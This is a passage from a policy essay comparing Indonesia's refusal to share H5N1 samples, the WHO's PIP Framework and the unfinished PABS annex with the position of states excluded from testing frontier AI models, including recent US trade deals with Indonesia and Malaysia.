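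Others read "information" in its ordinary sense, as facts and knowledge. The regulations' examples of what a state must report include laboratory results and the number of deaths, but not samples. A separate article mentions "biological substances", which suggests that the drafters distinguished these from information. An earlier draft required states to provide "materials and samples", though only after a suspected deliberate release, and the final text omits this requirement.

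This narrower reading is more convincing. The 2006 resolution that the American side relied on asked for "information and relevant biological materials", as if these were two separate things, and asked members to comply "on a voluntary basis". Rourke adds that governments would not have needed to negotiate the PIP Framework if the regulations had already settled the matter. That point is only suggestive, because governments sometimes write a new agreement to clarify an old one. Geng and Yu report that the question is still controversial.

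Indonesia could also fall back on Article 57 of the regulations, which preserves states' rights under other treaties. This helps explain why it relied so heavily on the biodiversity convention. But under the same article, states should interpret the regulations and other treaties so that they are compatible, which brings back the original disagreement. Fidler concluded that the competing interpretations might matter less than the fact that Indonesia had the viruses.

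### The charge of blackmail

Indonesia could have had the right to withhold virus samples and still have been wrong to do so. In 2007 Caplan and Curry, whom Rourke quotes, accused it of "moral blackmail", though they also thought the refusal "innovative, perhaps even courageous".

Whether it is fair to call Indonesia's refusal to share "blackmail" depends on what Indonesia already owed. A doctor who refuses to treat a dying patient until the hospital raises his pay is withholding something he owes, while a farmer who holds out for a better price for rice is only bargaining. If countries have a duty to share dangerous viruses, Indonesia was more like the doctor. That duty could be moral even if the regulations did not impose it.

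Withholding the viruses could have caused serious harm. Without them, scientists were less able to track H5N1 or keep diagnostic tests up to date. A missed warning would have endangered people in neighbouring countries as well as Indonesians, and many of those countries were as poor as Indonesia and no more to blame for how companies sold vaccines.

Two Indonesian diplomats, Somantri and Siahaan (2008), denied any such danger in *International solidarity secures global health*. They wrote that Indonesia had a new high-security laboratory where its own experts could watch for pandemic strains, and that it would share samples with anyone who accepted its contract, promised not to use them commercially and provided benefits in return. But a laboratory in Indonesia could not replace a network that compared viruses from many countries. Denying the danger also undermines Indonesia's strategy, because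 if withholding the viruses did no harm, no one had a reason to make concessions to get them.

Somantri and Siahaan compared the vaccine makers to someone who borrows a bicycle, repaints it and sells it back to its owner at a higher price. The comparison conveys the resentment over patents well but describes ownership less well, since Indonesia had not wanted the virus and still had it after sending a sample away.

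Rourke answers the moral criticism by arguing that a government is obliged to look after its own citizens' health. Indonesia had good reason to worry about its citizens. According to Somantri and Siahaan, Europe and North America had 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make influenza vaccine but 10 per cent of its population. However, Supari wrote that she had turned down an offer of vaccine for Indonesia. If her duty to Indonesians had been the whole justification, she should probably have accepted. Her refusal makes more sense as a demand for fairness to every country that supplies viruses, but then the risk to people in those countries counts against it.

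Many scientists agreed with the demand. Between 2005 and 2008, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,436 people in five countries, including researchers and members of ethics committees. They asked whether contracts for transferring human tissue samples should guarantee the source country access to resulting products, such as drugs. The share who agreed was 89 per cent in Egypt, 80 in India, 77 in China, 70 in South Korea and 47 in Japan. Outside Japan the survey used convenience samples, so the percentages are rough. The survey did not ask whether a country should withhold samples during an outbreak to obtain that guarantee.

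Indonesia could have sent samples for surveillance while forbidding commercial use until it had an agreement. That would have answered most of the moral objection, but Indonesia would have given up much of its leverage, because foreign governments would have had the warning they feared losing.

### An excluded state's claim to data and markets

Like Indonesia, an excluded state starts with sovereign authority over people, resources and activities on its territory. It can therefore withhold its own records, restrict what companies do with personal data, and set conditions for selling AI services to its residents.

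Governments often call their authority over data "data sovereignty", but for personal data this is a power to regulate and seldom ownership. The people it describes may have rights over it, and the companies that collected it hold the copies. The closest equivalent to a virus sample in a government freezer is a record that the state keeps itself, such as one from a public hospital. The state has a better claim to these records because it can decline to release them.

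Many states have also passed data-localisation laws, which require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. These laws make it easier for local courts and regulators to reach the data. They do not always prevent a company from sending a copy abroad, so a state that wants to withhold data also has to restrict copies.

A state can still assert a right to something that has left its territory. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, foreign laboratories took samples from West Africa, sometimes without permission. Rourke reports that at a WHO meeting in August 2015, countries in the region insisted that the samples were their property and that nobody should destroy them without asking. According to the meeting's report, returning some of them "may be impractical". *US-Indonesia trade deal concerns private data commercialization* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) notes that the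 EU's data protection law similarly covers people's data wherever a company processes it. Enforcing such a claim against a company with no presence in the country is much harder.

No treaty gives states the rights over data that the biodiversity convention gives them over genetic resources. A developer that trains a model on Indonesian text owes the Indonesian government no share of the benefits under international law. Even the status of genetic sequences, which are information read directly from biological material, has been contentious. Geng and Yu explain that the Nagoya Protocol does not expressly mention sequences, and that the convention's members later set up a separate mechanism and a fund for sharing the benefits of their use. If sequences needed their own arrangement, nobody is likely to accept that the convention already covers medical records or news articles.

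An excluded state can therefore often refuse to hand over data, but it has no recognised right to a place in AI testing in return. It has no treaty to cite for such a claim, whereas Indonesia could cite the convention for its claim to vaccine, although the legal basis was doubtful.

A state's power to regulate its own market is better established. Governments routinely require companies to show that a medicine or a car is safe before selling it, and they could require the same for an AI model. But a state can give up part of this power by treaty, and two excluded states have signed agreements with the United States that would do so.

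### The US agreements with Indonesia and Malaysia

Malaysia signed its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in October 2025, and Indonesia signed a similar one in February 2026, both to limit the tariffs President Trump had imposed. Business Standard's *Indonesia signs trade deal with Trump admin, tariffs slashed to 19%* reported that Indonesia's rate would otherwise have been 32 per cent.

The *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) shares much of its digital chapter with the Malaysian text, which Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) published in *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*. The differences mostly leave Malaysia more room to regulate than Indonesia.

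| Subject | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Ensure transfers for business; recognise US data protection as adequate | Ensure transfers for business |
| Requiring access to technology as a condition of doing business | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Exceptions | Government purchases; specific inquiries by regulators or courts | The same, plus critical infrastructure, financial safety and changes to software needed to comply with the law |
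| Right to regulate digital trade in the public interest | No statement | Stated in a footnote |
| New digital agreements that jeopardise essential US interests | Communicate with Washington first | Consult Washington first |
| Notice for leaving | 30 days | 180 days |

The data clauses concern transfers by businesses. Indonesia would give up an important legal ground for stopping companies from sending personal data to the United States by recognising American data protection as adequate. An annex also restricts Indonesia's power to make financial companies process data locally. But the clauses do not require either government to release its own records, so a ministry could still withhold them from an AI developer.

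The agreements do more to limit conditions on market access. Suppose Indonesia required an American developer to let Indonesian officials test its next model before selling it in the country. Under Article 3.4, Indonesia may not make American companies "provide access to a particular technology" or to "proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. The developer could plausibly argue that an unreleased model is both. Indonesia could answer that its testers would only query the model remotely and never receive the weights, but the clause covers access as well as transfer.

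Article 3.4 applies whether or not a rule discriminates, so applying the rule equally to Chinese and Indonesian developers would not avoid the problem. Equal treatment would help with a different clause, which forbids discrimination against American digital services.

The exception for regulators might help, since it lets them demand a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" or enforcement action. A test of one named model could count as a specific examination, but a standing programme of tests for every new model probably would not. The exception also probably does not extend to a model's weights, since no programmer wrote them as code.

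Malaysia has better options. It could demand access to software used in critical infrastructure, possibly including a model that helps run a power grid, to the extent needed to keep the infrastructure working. Another exception lets it protect the soundness of banks and payment systems. Both governments could make testing a condition of their own purchases, since Article 3.4 does not apply to procurement.

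The United States would not have to prove a breach before an independent tribunal. Each side can decide for itself that the other has broken the agreement, and act under its own law after seeking consultations where practicable. Either country could also leave the agreement. A state can therefore still demand evaluation access in exchange for entry to its market, but the agreements increase its own loss from withholding, which is w in the model set out earlier.

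Neither agreement appears to be in force yet. Both contain firm obligations, but these apply only after each side has notified the other that it has completed its legal procedures. On 7 October 2026, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described Indonesia's agreement as "proposed". In July, the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify Malaysia's, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). The agreements' pending status explains some of the contradictory descriptions of them. The Malaysian digital minister called Malaysia's agreement non-binding, according to The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025), whereas *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions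 in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the technology lobby group CCIA, counts both among ten agreements that "constitute binding trade commitments".

Both countries also have less reason to ratify than they had to sign. On 20 February 2026, a day after the Indonesian signing, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the agreements (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt assessing developments after Trump's tariffs struck down*, 2026). The United States has since imposed new tariffs under another law, at 10 per cent for both Malaysia (Xinhua, *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM*, 2026) and Indonesia (Antara News, *Indonesia now faces 10 percent US reciprocal tariff*, 2026). The agreements set a rate of 19 per cent, though with exemptions for many products.

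The US trade agreements have also raised concerns about sovereignty in Indonesia and Malaysia. Indonesian associations and experts warned that their country's agreement weakens control over data (The Jakarta Post, *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, promised to tighten loosely worded clauses before ratification and told parliament that nobody would buy Malaysia's sovereignty for a 19 per cent tariff (Malay Mail, *New Miti minister vows to tighten ART provisions during ratification talks*, 2026). Neither government can ignore Washington, however, because it could raise tariffs again whether or not they ratify.

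### Who would be harmed

Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples put people at risk in countries that had no part in the dispute. Withholding data from an AI developer would usually do less harm to outsiders. If Indonesia withheld its hospital records, the developer's medical model might be slightly worse, and Indonesian patients might lose most. A government could defend withholding data more easily than Indonesia defended withholding samples, but the refusal would also frighten fewer people into making concessions.

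Sharing data can also do harm. A patient loses little when a laboratory sends a virus abroad, but medical records can expose private facts about the people they describe. A government may have good reason to withhold records even if it wants nothing in return. But if it blocks transfers to protect privacy and then permits them in exchange for evaluation access, it is trading away a protection it said its citizens needed.

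A state that closed its market to a developer would mainly hurt its own residents and businesses. They could lose tools they use every day, including models that find flaws in their software.

Withholding cooperation on security could be more like withholding a virus. Suppose a government discovers that criminals are using an AI model to hack hospitals, but refuses to tell anyone how until it gets evaluation access. Hospitals abroad would be exposed to attacks that a warning might have prevented, and the government would find it hard to rebut a charge of blackmail.

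## What the PIP Framework and the PABS annex exchange

Governments wrote the PIP Framework to prevent another dispute like the one with Indonesia. They kept the WHO's network of influenza laboratories, renamed it the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), and required companies that wanted pandemic viruses from it to sign contracts. After COVID-19, they began negotiating a similar exchange for other pathogens. A state excluded from frontier AI testing would need to negotiate its own terms to trade something for evaluation access, and the Framework has been in use long enough to show how such terms can work and fail.

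The Framework is a World Health Assembly resolution, not a treaty. In WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2011), member states recognise "a commitment to share on an equal footing" both viruses and benefits, but the passage on sending viruses only sets out what they "should" do. A month before the text was adopted, some negotiators still wanted to call it "Guidelines". The Framework's binding obligations come from the contracts that laboratories and companies accept under it.

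### The contracts

Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1) governs transfers between laboratories in the network. Laboratories accept it when they join, so they do not have to negotiate when a patient falls ill. A laboratory that sends a virus agrees that the others may use it and pass it on. Recipients must record transfers in a WHO tracking system, try to include the sender's scientists in their research, and credit them in publications. Neither side should seek patents on the material. These terms meet several of Indonesia's complaints, but SMTA1 does not guarantee the sending country any vaccine.

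The vaccine comes from SMTA2, the WHO's standard contract with a company or laboratory outside the network that receives viruses. Under WHO's *SMTA 2*, the recipient selects commitments from a list, and the WHO sets a timetable for them in consultation with an Advisory Group. A maker of vaccines or antivirals must select at least two of these six:

- Donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces it.
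- Reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.
- Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine.
- Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices.
- License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
- License its technology free of royalties to those manufacturers or to the WHO.

A footnote makes the 10 per cent negotiable within a range of 5 to 20. Companies that make only other products, such as diagnostic tests, select one commitment from a different list, and universities need only consider contributing.

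SMTA2 is less standard than its name suggests. In theory, a company could choose the two kinds of licence and owe the WHO no vaccine. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke (2021) point out in *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines* that countries hand over their viruses on fixed terms, while companies negotiate terms that appear to be quite favourable to them.

Manufacturers that use the network also pay the WHO an annual Partnership Contribution. The Framework sets the total at half of the network's running costs, or US$28 million a year according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* (web page, archived 2020). Each company's share depends on its sales of seasonal influenza vaccine, so the largest sellers pay millions. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, payment is not mandatory, but most manufacturers pay.

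The WHO originally planned to spend 70 per cent of this money on preparing for a pandemic and keep 30 per cent in reserve for responding to one. It now draws up six-year spending plans with the Advisory Group. Manufacturers may comment on the drafts, and some are frustrated that the WHO seems to take little notice.

The Advisory Group has 18 members, three from each of the WHO's six regions. The director-general appoints them from among policymakers, public health experts and influenza specialists. They monitor how the Framework is working and advise the director-general, but only the World Health Assembly can change the text.

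### One virus and one manufacturer

Suppose a woman in Surabaya catches H5N1 from her chickens, and Indonesia's national influenza centre identifies the virus. Under the PIP Framework, Indonesia should send material from every such case, as far as feasible, to a WHO centre of its choice, such as the one in Melbourne. By sending it, Indonesia consents to any later transfer that follows the standard contracts, so nobody has to ask Indonesia again.

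Scientists in Melbourne receive the virus under SMTA1 and find that existing vaccine strains would protect poorly against it. A laboratory in the network prepares a new candidate vaccine virus, and a European manufacturer asks for it. The company is outside the network, so it needs an SMTA2, in which it agrees to donate 10 per cent of any pandemic vaccine and to license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. It can then start developing a vaccine. Indonesia has so far received a laboratory analysis and credit for its scientists.

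A year later the virus begins to spread between people. The company makes 200 million doses over the next twelve months and owes the WHO 20 million of them. If it makes 10 million in the first month, it must hand over a million that month. Without this rule, a company could fill every order from rich countries first and still keep its promise by the end of the twelve months.

The WHO distributes the doses according to public health risk and need. It gives priority to developing countries, particularly those with cases. Indonesia might rank high under these criteria, but supplying the virus would not raise its priority. If Indonesia had contained its outbreak while the virus was spreading through Nigeria, Nigeria could receive doses first.

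Indonesia could not sue the company if the vaccine failed to arrive, because SMTA1 covers the Indonesian laboratory's dealings with the rest of the network and the company's contract is with the WHO. Whether Indonesia gets any vaccine therefore depends on how well the WHO negotiates and enforces its contracts with companies.

### What the WHO has obtained

By July 2026 the WHO had signed SMTA2s with 17 vaccine manufacturers, which together account for an estimated 87 per cent of future pandemic influenza vaccine production. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), who all work for the WHO, calculate in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* that these contracts give the organization access to about 11 per cent of global production. In the best case this would be around 940 million doses in the first year.

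Their figures imply total production of about 8.5 billion doses, compared with the 2.5 billion that consultants expected in 2009. The WHO's share, 940 million doses, would still be only one for every nine people in the world. Many people would probably need two doses against an unfamiliar virus, in which case the share would protect 470 million people. That is much more than Indonesia could have counted on in 2007, but still far less than developing countries would need.

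The WHO has collected more than US$350 million in Partnership Contributions and used it to support work in 86 countries. That averages about $4 million per country, before subtracting the reserve and spending on the WHO's own activities. Rawlings and colleagues report that the money directly helped 37 countries update their influenza pandemic plans and 16 bring their medicines regulators up to a standard the WHO considers stable and well functioning.

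Some of this work may also have helped during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the 48 countries whose regulators received support under the Framework, 47 licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine. Eight of the countries had received no vaccine in the 2009 influenza pandemic but licensed a COVID-19 vaccine within 15 days of the WHO's emergency approval. It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the Framework, because governments were under enormous pressure to license COVID-19 vaccines anyway.

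No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so no manufacturer has yet had to divert pandemic vaccine to the WHO while its other customers were demanding it.

### Seasonal influenza and genetic sequences

The Framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. It excludes seasonal influenza viruses, which account for most of the network's everyday work and are used to make the vaccine that manufacturers sell each year. A country that sends a seasonal virus gains no claim on the vaccine a company makes from it. Yet companies' seasonal sales determine how much they pay for access to pandemic viruses.

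Genetic sequences are a bigger gap. The Framework's contracts apply to "PIP Biological Materials", which include patients' samples, viruses, modified viruses and RNA extracted from a virus, but not the sequence read from that RNA. The European manufacturer must therefore sign an SMTA2 to order a vial of the Surabaya virus, but not to download the sequence and synthesise the genes itself.

This gap mattered less in 2011, when manufacturers usually wanted a physical virus that would grow in eggs, than it does now that some companies make vaccines by synthesizing genetic material directly from a sequence. It also creates a conflict within the Framework, because encouraging laboratories to share sequences quickly makes it easier for companies to do without the physical materials.

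Governments have tried to fix this and failed. Experts who reviewed the Framework in 2016 recommended adding sequences to the definition. In 2019 the World Health Assembly made a smaller change to SMTA2, requiring a contract for some indirect uses of biological materials. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development*, the United States insisted that the amendment did not extend benefit-sharing to sequences, while Indonesia and Thailand still wanted sequences treated the same as samples.

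Since 17 manufacturers have already signed contracts, the gap is most useful to companies that have not. But it also weakens the WHO's position in negotiations with new companies and in contract renewals, because a company can decline and use the sequence instead. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* raises a related doubt about whether the WHO has as much bargaining power as governments expected when they made it the intermediary. In the earlier model, published sequences raise s, the chance of finding a substitute.

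### Whether the benefits would arrive

The Framework's best-known critic is Rourke, the historian of viral sovereignty cited earlier. In *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient* (2019), Rourke concluded that both standard contracts secure access to viruses for the WHO and companies but may fail to secure benefits for the countries that supply the viruses.

Her conclusion follows from when each side has to deliver. Countries send viruses before a pandemic, and companies can use them at once. Companies deliver vaccine only during a pandemic, when every government wants it and they would be most tempted to break the contract. By then the supplying country has given up its virus and depends entirely on the WHO to enforce the contract, and the WHO has no police or courts of its own.

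Rawlings and colleagues defend the Framework by comparing it with COVAX, the scheme through which the WHO and its partners tried to distribute COVID-19 vaccines fairly. COVAX bought doses and collected donations after the pandemic had begun, when rich countries had already reserved most of the supply. A year after vaccines became available, only 4 per cent of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated. Under the Framework, companies have committed in advance to supply the WHO with a percentage of the vaccine they produce, so it would not have to compete for doses during the emergency. Rawlings and colleagues argue that the response to COVID-19 would have been fairer if the virus had been influenza.

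An advance contract is better than an appeal for donations, but Rawlings and colleagues concede that the contracts are subject to national export rules and that vaccine-producing countries restricted exports during COVID-19. SMTA2 secures the manufacturer's agreement but not its home government's, so a manufacturer willing to supply the WHO could still be unable to export the doses. Indonesia had met the same obstacle in 2007.

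Eccleston-Turner and Rourke think exchanging viruses for vaccine was a mistake because it encourages countries to hold on to samples until they are offered more, and encourages companies to look for ways around the terms. It also makes people's access to vaccine depend on what their government has to trade. They would have countries share viruses freely and guarantee access to medicines separately, as a human right.

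Governments tried something close to this proposal with COVID-19. Scientists shared the virus's sequence early, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly, but poor countries still had to wait for them. Separating the two goals would work if rich governments reliably pursued both, but Indonesia withheld its viruses because it had concluded that they would not.

### Whether another country could refuse

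Rourke writes that the Framework only "ostensibly resolved" the conflict with Indonesia and that nothing in it prevents another refusal. The Framework's wording supports her, since it says only that member states "should" provide viruses "as feasible". Eccleston-Turner and Rourke add that a country may instead make its own agreement with a company under its domestic law. Indonesia was attempting this with Baxter in 2007.

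SMTA1 binds laboratories in the network, but its terms govern how they handle viruses that a country has chosen to send. Geng and Yu explain that the WHO's 2017 guidance on which viruses to ship set no enforceable deadlines, and that national approval procedures can still delay shipments. They also list H7N9, an avian influenza virus that emerged after the Framework, among the outbreaks that led to further disputes over samples or sequences.

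A country that refused to share would not necessarily lose its vaccine, either. The WHO allocates doses by risk and need, and does not give less to countries that fail to share viruses. This is sensible for public health, since an outbreak in an uncooperative country also endangers its neighbours. But it makes the link between sharing viruses and receiving benefits weak for any one country, even though the link holds for the membership as a whole.

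The Framework probably makes it harder to justify refusing to share viruses. In 2007 Indonesia could complain that the network offered it nothing, but a government that refused today would have to explain why a share of 940 million doses and years of financial support were inadequate. If manufacturers failed to deliver in a pandemic, that case against refusing would no longer hold, and other countries might well refuse as Indonesia did.

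### Vaccine and a voice in decisions

States mainly gained material benefits, namely money for laboratories and regulators and a claim to future vaccines. They gained less power over decisions.

Countries that supply viruses did gain some influence under the PIP Framework. Experts from every region sit on its Advisory Group, whereas in 2007 Indonesia had to take its complaint to Geneva. The tracking system lets a country see where its virus has gone. Any amendment needs the approval of the World Health Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. The Framework also recognises that a virus leaves the network with the consent of the country that supplied it.

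But Indonesia gives that consent automatically when it ships the sample, and cannot object to a particular company later. It also does not choose which commitments a manufacturer makes or set the criteria for distributing vaccine, which the WHO will finalise at the start of a pandemic. The Advisory Group can influence these decisions but does not make them.

The same distinction applies to the two kinds of access to AI models. Use access resembles a delivery of vaccine, because the recipient gets something useful that someone else has already judged fit to release. Evaluation access is more like a place in the laboratory that assesses the virus. The Framework shows that states can trade for goods, but it is weaker evidence that they can trade for a role in technical decisions.

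### The terms of the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus, so the Framework did not apply to it. In December 2021 the WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and on 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

Developing countries cared most about access and benefit-sharing. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* (Cranston, 2025) counts how often low- and middle-income countries referred to each article in more than 15 hours of recorded sessions from November 2023 to March 2024. Benefit-sharing came first with 58 references, followed by technology transfer and financing with 53 each. The recordings cover only a small part of the talks, and countries may save their real priorities for private meetings, but the count fits what has happened since.

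Article 12 of the agreement sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system and, like the PIP Framework, puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it is producing against the pathogen. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility according to its nature and capacity. The WHO distributes the products by public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

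A company making 200 million doses would have a target of 40 million and would donate at least 20 million of those.

| | PIP Framework | Pandemic Agreement, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza viruses with pandemic potential | Pathogens with pandemic potential, still to be defined in detail |
| Genetic sequences | Outside the benefit contracts | Included, on terms still in dispute |
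| Vaccine for the WHO | Usually 10 per cent, if the company selects this option | Target of 20 per cent, at least half of it donated |
| Treatments and tests | Depends on the company's selection | The same target as for vaccine |
| Companies covered | Those that receive materials from the network | "Participating" manufacturers, still to be defined |
| Status | In use since 2011 | Not in force |

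These terms apply only to "participating" manufacturers. A treaty binds states, so a manufacturer owes the WHO nothing until it signs a contract. The 20 per cent is a target, and it applies only in a pandemic emergency, so an outbreak that kills thousands in one region might not qualify. Article 12 leaves the details to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

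### The missed deadline

The annex was due at the World Health Assembly in May 2026. The African region rejected the draft text at what should have been the last round of talks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Tense start to final pandemic agreement talks*, and Pakistan warned against rushing to "manufacture a multilateral success". On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed more time and would present the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, or to a special session before then.

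The main dispute is over whether a company must sign a contract before it gets a pathogen or its sequence. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developed countries want samples and sequences to move quickly, in some proposals to anonymous users, and have resisted compulsory contracts. Developing countries want users to register and sign enforceable contracts. No one can ask a company for vaccine without knowing that it downloaded the sequence, so the PIP Framework's gap over sequences could reappear in a treaty that expressly covers them.

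Developed countries defend their position on grounds of urgency and flexibility. Registration takes time and may deter researchers who will never make a product, and the quick release of the COVID-19 sequence is a good argument for openness. But the need for speed is no reason a company could not agree to terms in advance, as 17 influenza vaccine manufacturers have done.

Developing countries won a partial concession in the spring. They wanted the standard contract to be part of the annex, as SMTA2 is part of the PIP Framework. Japan, Switzerland and the EU tried to keep out wording on contracts. Under the draft decision that extended the talks, negotiators are to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", according to Third World Network.

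Countries also disagree about when benefits should begin. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that cause serious outbreaks but have not promised vaccines or medicines until an outbreak becomes a pandemic. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a delegate from a developing country who said that without contracts and benefits in the early stages "we will not be able to take obligations to share". Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, so the account favours developing countries, but the delegate's objection is understandable. Most dangerous pathogens never cause a pandemic, so under such terms a country could share them for decades and receive nothing from the 20 per cent.

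Negotiators have also not agreed that sharing should be a legal duty. At the September 2026 round, many countries, particularly developed ones, wanted governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worried that a country might find such a pathogen and not report it because it posed no immediate risk. Other countries replied that scientists sometimes find new pathogens in remote animal populations, and that governments should first assess the danger. These countries are unlikely to accept a firm duty to share before they know what they will get in return.

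The two sides even disagreed over whether the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential should say "including" or "comprised of". Ramakrishnan reports that most developed countries preferred "including", which would leave room to add others later and so widen access. Many developing countries preferred "comprised of", which would limit the system to what the definition lists, so countries would know exactly what they were agreeing to share.

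The ninth round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and also ended without an agreed annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that negotiators renewed their promise to finish by May 2027. By then they will have spent nearly two years on the annex, a little less than the PIP negotiators spent on intellectual property and contracts after settling most of their text.

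### Keeping pathogens under national control

The African Group has proposed a different design, which it calls a federated model. Pathogen samples and sequences would stay under the control of their country of origin or a regional centre. A manufacturer that wanted them would have to accept an access agreement with that country or centre and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Algeria asked negotiators to discuss the proposal in November on behalf of the African Group and three other countries.

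Under the PIP Framework, Indonesia consents to every later transfer of the Surabaya virus when it first hands the virus over. Under the federated model, it could still refuse a company that had not signed, so the supplier would keep its bargaining power for longer. The model would also cover sequences, because a company could not download one anonymously. Algeria's delegate said that suppliers would not trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience", a phrase very close to the title of Rourke's 2019 article.

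The proposal is weak in practice because a sequence is easy to copy and an outbreak seldom stays in one country. If a traveller carries a new virus from Kenya to Germany, a German laboratory can sequence it and publish the result, as the Americans could have done with Zika once it reached Puerto Rico. Separate access agreements could also slow research when speed matters most, particularly if several countries have slightly different versions of the virus. A regional centre with standard terms would reduce the delay, but researchers could still get the virus or its sequence elsewhere.

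Pakistan's delegate answered a version of this objection in November, saying that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. The point has some merit, since a large company may prefer a lawful and well-documented supply to a sequence of uncertain origin, especially if it expects to seek approval for a product in many countries. In an emergency, though, a company that already has a usable sequence will probably not wait for a contract.

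Indonesia spoke for the Group for Equity, a coalition from several regions, and told the meeting that no country wants its pandemic response "to depend on charity". Supari had used almost the same words nearly twenty years earlier.

The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and will not be bound by whatever the others agree. Its departure removed a government that had opposed extending the PIP Framework to sequences, although the EU, Japan and Switzerland have also resisted contracts in the current talks. It also left a major vaccine producer outside the agreement. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the US government would not have promised to let the doses leave the country.

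The United States has been making separate deals with some African countries. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time* warns that these could create routes for sharing critical data outside the PABS system. A government that accepts such a deal may get help sooner than it would from an unfinished treaty. But each deal gives the United States another source of pathogens and leaves the African Group with less to withhold when it asks for a rule that benefits everyone.

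## What excluded states would ask for and who could grant it

In return for sharing pathogens, the African Group's negotiators want a signed contract before any company downloads a sequence. Governments excluded from frontier AI testing have made vaguer demands. They ask for "access" or "inclusion", which can mean very different things, and no single body could grant them all.

### Four kinds of inclusion

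| Kind of inclusion | What the government could do | Influenza counterpart | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use access | Run the model, for example to find flaws in its own software | Vaccine doses | The developer, if its home government allows the export |
| Briefing on test results | Learn what testers found | Surveillance reports | The testers or the developer |
| Evaluation access | Test an unreleased model itself | A laboratory's place in the network | The developer, with its home government's consent |
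| Say over release | Delay, restrict or stop a model | A seat on the governing body | The home government by law, or the developer by agreement |

A briefing spares a government the work of testing but limits it to what the testers chose to examine and disclose. A health ministry that reads the influenza network's reports is in the same position, since it learns which strains are spreading without studying them itself. A government with evaluation access can choose its own questions, as scientists at a WHO collaborating centre can. The last comparison in the table is the loosest, because the World Health Assembly makes rules about sharing viruses and vaccines but does not approve individual vaccines.

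A government can have one kind of inclusion without the others. In 2006 Indonesia had a seat in the Assembly and could read the network's vaccine recommendations, but it could not get vaccine. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names the US government and Britain's AISI among those who tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. In June 2026, soon after the launch, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and British users lost the model with everyone else. Britain had no legal authority over the company, as Washington did, and AISI's part in the testing gave it no way to prevent the loss.

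Use access does not provide the other kinds of access either. A bank that runs Claude Mythos on its own code does not learn what testers found about Mythos itself. India's experience in 2026 shows how much a large, friendly country could obtain by asking for use access.

### India's request for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and its first partners included no Indian company. Indian ministers were alarmed, and Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, told banks to strengthen their defences against the model. By the end of the month the government was also trying to obtain it. Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* relayed a report that officials were negotiating with Washington for access so that Indian companies could protect critical infrastructure. Sitharaman confirmed that the IT ministry was talking to the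 US administration, Anthropic and companies already testing the model.

Indian officials seem to have used "equitable" to mean that they did not want to favour some Indian companies over others, a narrower concern than Indonesia's complaint about vaccines. Nothing in their public statements suggests that they were asking for a rule to benefit every excluded country, or for a chance to test Anthropic's next model.

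American officials hesitated over wider access to Mythos for two reasons, according to Bloomberg reports cited by Techlusive (2026). A model that finds security holes also helps people exploit them, so each new user added to the risk of misuse. Wider access could also take up computing power that the US government wanted for itself. In that respect Mythos was like a vaccine in a pandemic, because capacity was limited and the home government expected to be served first.

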